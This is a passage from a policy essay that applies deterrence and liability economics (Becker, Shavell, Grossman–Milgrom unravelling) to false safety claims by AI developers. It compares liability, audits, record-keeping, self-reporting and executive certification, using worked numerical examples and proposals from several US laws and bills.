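Becker's model also provides the best theoretical argument against audits. Halving the chance of punishment while doubling its size leaves the expected loss unchanged and saves money on detection. A government could therefore skip audits and set the fine at $300 million, which, added to the other $100 million, would reach the $400 million needed. Anthropic could afford the fine, which is less than 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The EU's maximum fine, which could be roughly $1 billion for Anthropic, would be more than enough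 even with a 5% chance of punishment, if the company expected to pay the full amount.

That last condition is hard to meet. Officials often hesitate to impose a fine that seems out of proportion to the offence, and the FDA never collected any of the billions it could have claimed from sponsors of clinical trials. Very large fines also frighten honest companies. If a developer sees a 1% chance that a court will wrongly punish it over an accurate figure, publishing that figure has an expected cost of $10,000 with a $1 million fine and $3 million with a $300 million fine. At the larger fine, many developers would stop publishing anything the law didn't require.

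Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to think a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier punishment. In his model, that is true only of offenders who like taking risks. A cautious company would react more strongly to a heavier fine, so his model doesn't settle whether AI developers would fear a rare disaster more than a regular check.

Taking back the profits of a false statement is not enough either. If a misleading claim raised the price of a share offering the size of Anthropic's by 1%, the company would receive about $800 million more. If the truth later came out and removed that 1%, investors could claim back roughly the same amount, but only if they won. A remedy equal to the gain therefore leaves the company better off on average whenever p is below 100%.

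The gains from a false safety figure could also be much larger than $20 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came to about $850 million a week. If a new model would add 10% to that, a score that avoided a one-week delay would be worth about $85 million before costs. Even the annual audit in the example, with its expected loss of $63 million, would not deter a developer from faking the score unless F + R rose to about $137 million. Audits therefore allow penalties of a reasonable size to work, but penalties are still needed.

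### Mistakes, and harms that nobody can repay

The model so far assumes the developer knows its figure is false. A company can't weigh the gain from an error it hasn't noticed, such as OpenAI's misconfigured health test, so a penalty can only give it a reason to check more carefully.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that people who are legally liable for the harm they cause take too little care if victims might not sue, or if they could cause more harm than they could pay for.

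Suppose that if a developer spends x million dollars checking a safety claim, the chance that a mistake gets through and causes $100 million of harm is 1/(1 + x). The total of checking costs and expected harm is lowest when the developer spends $9 million, which leaves a 10% chance of harm. But if victims successfully sue in only 5% of cases, the developer expects to pay $5 million for each harmful mistake. It then minimizes its own costs by spending about $1.2 million on checking, which leaves a 45% chance of harm.

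Limited assets have a similar effect. If a mistake could do $10 billion of damage, the developer in this example should spend $99 million on checking. A start-up with only $400 million to lose would spend $19 million, even if victims were certain to sue. Payment cannot undo deaths, and some companies could not pay for a catastrophe on the scale that the state laws address.

Regulation has the opposite weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator doesn't know how much danger each company poses, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. The standard can then be lower, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. But if lawsuits are so unlikely, or companies' assets so small, that liability barely affects anyone, the standard alone has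 to control the risk.

An audit requirement can do more than Shavell's regulatory standard. It sets a minimum amount of checking and also produces evidence for lawsuits, which raises the chance that a court will learn what the company did.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation suits an activity better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each method costs to run. AI developers know far more about the risk than any official, which favours liability. Liability is also cheaper, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while auditors work every year. The possible size of the harm and the difficulty of bringing a case favour regulation, at least for claims about weapons and loss of control. Bad tax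 advice from a chatbot is closer to the ordinary accidents that Shavell thought courts could mostly handle.

The good-faith exceptions in the state laws remove the fine for reasonable mistakes, but a wrong figure stays in print until somebody finds it. An auditor can look for it without having to blame anyone. Suppose a developer publishes 200 figures and four are wrong. An auditor who examines 50 at random and recognizes 60% of the wrong ones in that sample has about a 48% chance of finding at least one. The auditor might then find others by tracing the cause of the first.

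Fines also come after the harm. If a developer understates its model's ability to help with a cyberattack, an auditor who finds this before the release can prevent the attack, whereas a penalty two years later can only discourage the next developer. An annual audit could easily come too late as well, because the Illinois law doesn't tie the audit to a model's release. A developer could launch, replace and retire a model between two audits.

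### Auditors who miss things or look away

The 60% in the example assumes an auditor who wants to find false figures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that Illinois's system will by default lead to a "race to the bottom", because AI companies pay their own auditors and will prefer those who cause the least trouble. Before the reform in Gujarat, auditors paid by the companies they audited wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal.

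If an accommodating auditor finds only 10% of falsehoods, p rises from 5% to 14.5% and the expected loss to about $15 million, so a lie that gains $20 million is profitable again. The audit could even strengthen the incentive to lie. Customers trust an audited figure more, which increases G. Prosecutors and journalists may look less closely at a company with a clean report, and the company can cite the report as evidence of good faith. Bullock thinks Illinois's audit provisions are well designed and that the problem is the state's limited capacity to run a complicated programme for out-of-state technology companies.

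Auditors can also accuse honest companies. Suppose two of every 100 reported figures are false. An auditor who catches 60% of the false figures and wrongly faults 5% of the accurate ones will flag about six, of which only about one is false. Fining companies for every adverse finding would therefore mostly punish accurate reporting. An adverse finding should instead lead to questions and a chance for the developer to reply.

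### Why silence need not reveal bad news

A developer can avoid false statements by saying nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that silence should not help a seller whose claims buyers can trust. Suppose each developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and can either publish it truthfully or keep quiet. Buyers at first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, so every developer with more than 50 publishes. Buyers then realise that the silent developers score between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so those with more than 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developers have nothing to gain by publishing.

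A strong argument for relying on liability is that unravelling requires buyers to believe what companies publish, and penalties for lying can give them reason to. In theory, a government could punish false statements without requiring disclosure or commissioning audits, and companies would still disclose because sceptical buyers would assume the worst of those that stayed silent.

However, this result depends on several conditions that AI developers don't meet well. One is that buyers know the developer has a score to publish. If half of developers never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which, a silent developer may have no score to hide. With the same range of scores, every developer that scored below about 41 would then keep quiet, and buyers would assume a silent developer scored about 41. The real situation is similar, because AI developers, unlike the sponsors of clinical trials,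 don't have to register their tests.

Publishing also must have almost no downside for developers. If lost trade secrets or legal risk make publishing as bad for a developer as losing 10 points from its score, developers with scores below 20 will stay silent. Liability adds to the legal risk, so the law that makes published figures more credible also discourages developers from publishing them.

Everyone must also agree on which results are good. A high score on a virology test might please a pharmaceutical customer and alarm a regulator, so neither can be sure whether an unpublished score was high or low. Buyers must notice missing results and care about them, but few people choosing a chatbot will ask why the system card has no result for a particular weapons test.

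The fall in developers' average transparency score in 2025 is hard to reconcile with unravelling, the theory that companies disclose voluntarily because silence is taken as bad news, even allowing for the changes in scoring. Mandatory transparency reports help, because a missing report is easy to notice. But readers of a report that summarises five tests can't tell whether the developer ran a sixth, while an auditor with access to the computing logs could find out.

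### The case for transparency and liability first

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this view, lawmakers should require developers to publish their plans and results, hold them to what they publish, and learn from the first years before adding more requirements.

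Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, developed this position further. In *Be It Enacted*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that American courts already apply the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, to AI. Internet services have traditionally escaped much of it through a liability shield known as Section 230. He therefore saw no need for new liability laws and proposed only a transparency requirement for frontier developers. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combined this requirement with a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

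There are good arguments for relying on enforcement instead of mandatory audits. Courts judge a company's conduct on the evidence, whereas lawmakers have to guess in advance which tests will matter. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. An audit rule based on 2025 benchmarks would have been badly out of date a year later, when models had largely solved many of them. Mandatory audits would also create demand for auditors before anyone knew which ones were competent.

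Like Cotra's doubts about auditing, the argument is stronger against auditors judging a developer's safety measures than against auditors comparing published scores with the computing logs. The common law also leaves a gap, because it mostly compensates people who have suffered harm. A false score on a biological weapons test might harm nobody for years, or might contribute to a disaster whose cause nobody could trace. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of openness about developers' tests and safety measures makes it hard to assign liability even after harm occurs. They propose detailed safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. Liability therefore depends partly on the records that an audit would require.

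Ball's emphasis has since changed. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, he rejected both laissez-faire and a licensing regime in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, and argued that the private sector could do much of the work of verifying safety claims. He is also one of 48 authors listed on the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, although listed authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. He now works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the question. His case suggests that specialists are disagreeing less about whether outsiders should check developers and more about who appoints those outsiders and what they examine.

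### The case for verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expected enforcement only in "fairly egregious cases". In the model's terms, ARI claims that p is low.

States moved quickly against OpenAI in 2026, and supporters of the law can argue that p may therefore be higher than critics assumed. But California's case grew out of an attack that the victim noticed. It shows that officials will act on visible failures, but gives little indication of how often they would discover that a developer had left out four of its five test runs. The chance of detection differs greatly between kinds of figure. Liability alone may be enough for coding scores, because thousands of disappointed programmers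 could expose a lie, but a company that lies about an unreleased model may face almost no risk of exposure.

Brundage and colleagues give a different reason for audits, which holds even if every developer is honest. Many details that matter for safety should stay confidential, and most readers could not interpret them. Liability can't make a company publish what it has good reason to keep secret, so somebody has to examine the evidence in private and report a conclusion.

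Verification alone would not satisfy ARI, because SB 53 allows a company to write that it does essentially nothing about these risks. Bullock reports that xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. An auditor checking whether xAI had followed that framework would have little to examine and might well find no violations. A company that promised more could fail on a minor point and look worse than xAI.

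In its August 2026 blueprint, ARI (2026) therefore paired minimum federal standards with independent assurance that developers meet them. ARI wanted the government to provide that assurance, and its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no independent private market for it exists yet. A public inspector would avoid the race to the bottom that Bullock fears, because developers could not choose a different inspector. Brundage and colleagues are wary of depending entirely on governments, which may lack the necessary expertise and speed. Both concerns are reasonable, and they favor private auditors whom a public body selects and supervises.

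### What the companies want

The White House and some of the leading AI companies have released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards a self-regulatory standard. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

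The best case for self-regulation is that the companies know the technology and share an interest in avoiding a scandal, since one developer's deception could bring stricter rules for all of them. They could also change a shared standard within weeks. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) takes the opposite view. In the deterrence model, a voluntary promise carries no fine of its own. It might increase R if customers punished a company for breaking it, and a false claim to have kept it could support a deception suit. Neither effect helps much if nobody can see whether the company kept its promise.

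The largest developers have not opposed all audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*. One possible reason is that a company that reports honestly loses sales to a rival that exaggerates, so it benefits when someone checks the rival's figures. Companies that already invite METR into their offices would also find a legal duty easier to meet than competitors who don't. And developers may prefer an annual compliance audit to a licence for each new model.

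OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also includes third-party audits. An analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the audits and other important requirements depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told CIO Dive that audits work best when there are defined expectations to check against. If Congress required audits before anyone had written those expectations, developers could comply easily and gain an official-looking endorsement.

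### Designs that combine the two

Lawmakers have options between auditing every figure and auditing none. The table applies several of them to the earlier example, in which a developer gains $20 million from a false figure and loses $101 million if someone proves it false. It assumes that outsiders come to suspect one false figure in five and can prove a quarter of those cases, which gives the original 5% chance of proof. Better records raise that quarter to three-quarters.

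| Design | Chance that someone proves the figure false | Expected loss | Loss on exposure needed for each $1 of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability alone** | 5% | $5 million | $20.00 |
| **Liability with longer record-keeping** | 15% | $15 million | $6.67 |
| **Audit of a random third of figures** | 24% | $24 million | $4.17 |
| **Audit of a random fifth, with longer record-keeping** | 25% | $25 million | $3.97 |
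| **Audit of every figure** | 62% | $63 million | $1.61 |

Random audits look efficient because checking a third of the figures costs much less than checking all of them and still makes the $20 million lie unprofitable. The developer must not know which figures the auditor will choose or be able to alter the evidence afterwards. A public body could draw the sample after publication, much as the EPA repeats some of carmakers' fuel tests. But the margin is small, and checking a third of the figures would no longer be enough if auditors found only 40% of the false figures they examined.

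Longer record-keeping is probably the cheapest improvement. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep the logs, configuration files and outputs behind each published figure. A rule requiring this would help prosecutors, whistleblowers and auditors. The rule alone wouldn't be enough in the example, because somebody would still have to suspect a problem before the records were of any use. It would also be harder to apply to usage data, since keeping users' conversations for years would endanger their privacy.

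The law could also reward developers that correct their own figures. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that self-reporting saves money because the authorities don't have to detect people who come forward. It also replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one. Suppose a developer discovers that a published score is wrong, and a public correction would cost it $8 million, including embarrassment and a small fine. With liability alone, keeping quiet costs about $5 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. If an auditor might check a third of its figures, keeping quiet costs $24 million, so correcting the score becomes cheaper. Reducing the fine for prompt corrections would have a similar effect if it brought their cost below $5 million, but it would also make careless publication cheaper.

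The person who approves a false figure in a safety report may collect a bonus while shareholders pay the fine. Requiring executives to certify these reports personally would shift some of the loss to them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, already requires this of the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies for financial reports. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing it to be false can face up to 20 years in prison. If the bonus is $500,000 and p is 5%, an executive would have to face a personal loss of more than $10 million to be deterred, and a prison sentence might well count for that much.

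Executives who have to certify a report usually ask their staff to confirm the facts in writing, which creates useful records and makes it harder for the executives to claim ignorance. But certification won't reveal an error that everyone in the company has missed. It could also make executives insist on vaguer reports, unless the law specified what each report had to contain.

Another approach is to base audit requirements on the size of the company. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would place developers in three groups. Every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. "Large" developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill. A developer counts as large if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI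 development over 36 months, so the category would include well-funded start-ups that fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that a large developer's auditor would certify only that the company had followed its own framework. "Very large" developers would need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. This division is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but companies in the first group could still pass an audit by following a bare-bones framework.

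An audit also needs consequences. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 federal draft that would suspend state laws on AI development, provides for licensed auditors. Bullock considers it the best federal framework proposed so far because a federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and revoke an auditor's licence. He also warns that a developer might hire an auditor and hand over its records but not have to do anything meaningful about the findings. In that case F would be zero, and the audit would deter only if its results became public and customers cared. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends combining certified outside audits with serious civil and criminal penalties, so F would no longer be zero.

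Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, particularly in health and defence, and to settle whether insurance covers AI risks. Both steps would increase R without any new fine, because a developer with a bad audit might lose public contracts or pay more for insurance.

Audits could also concentrate on figures that outsiders can't check, such as results from unreleased models, counts of blocked actions and estimates of users in crisis, because false statements about these are the least likely to be caught. But a developer that knew auditors would never look at its coding scores could safely publish the most flattering of several runs. Auditing a small random sample of the remaining figures would remove that certainty.
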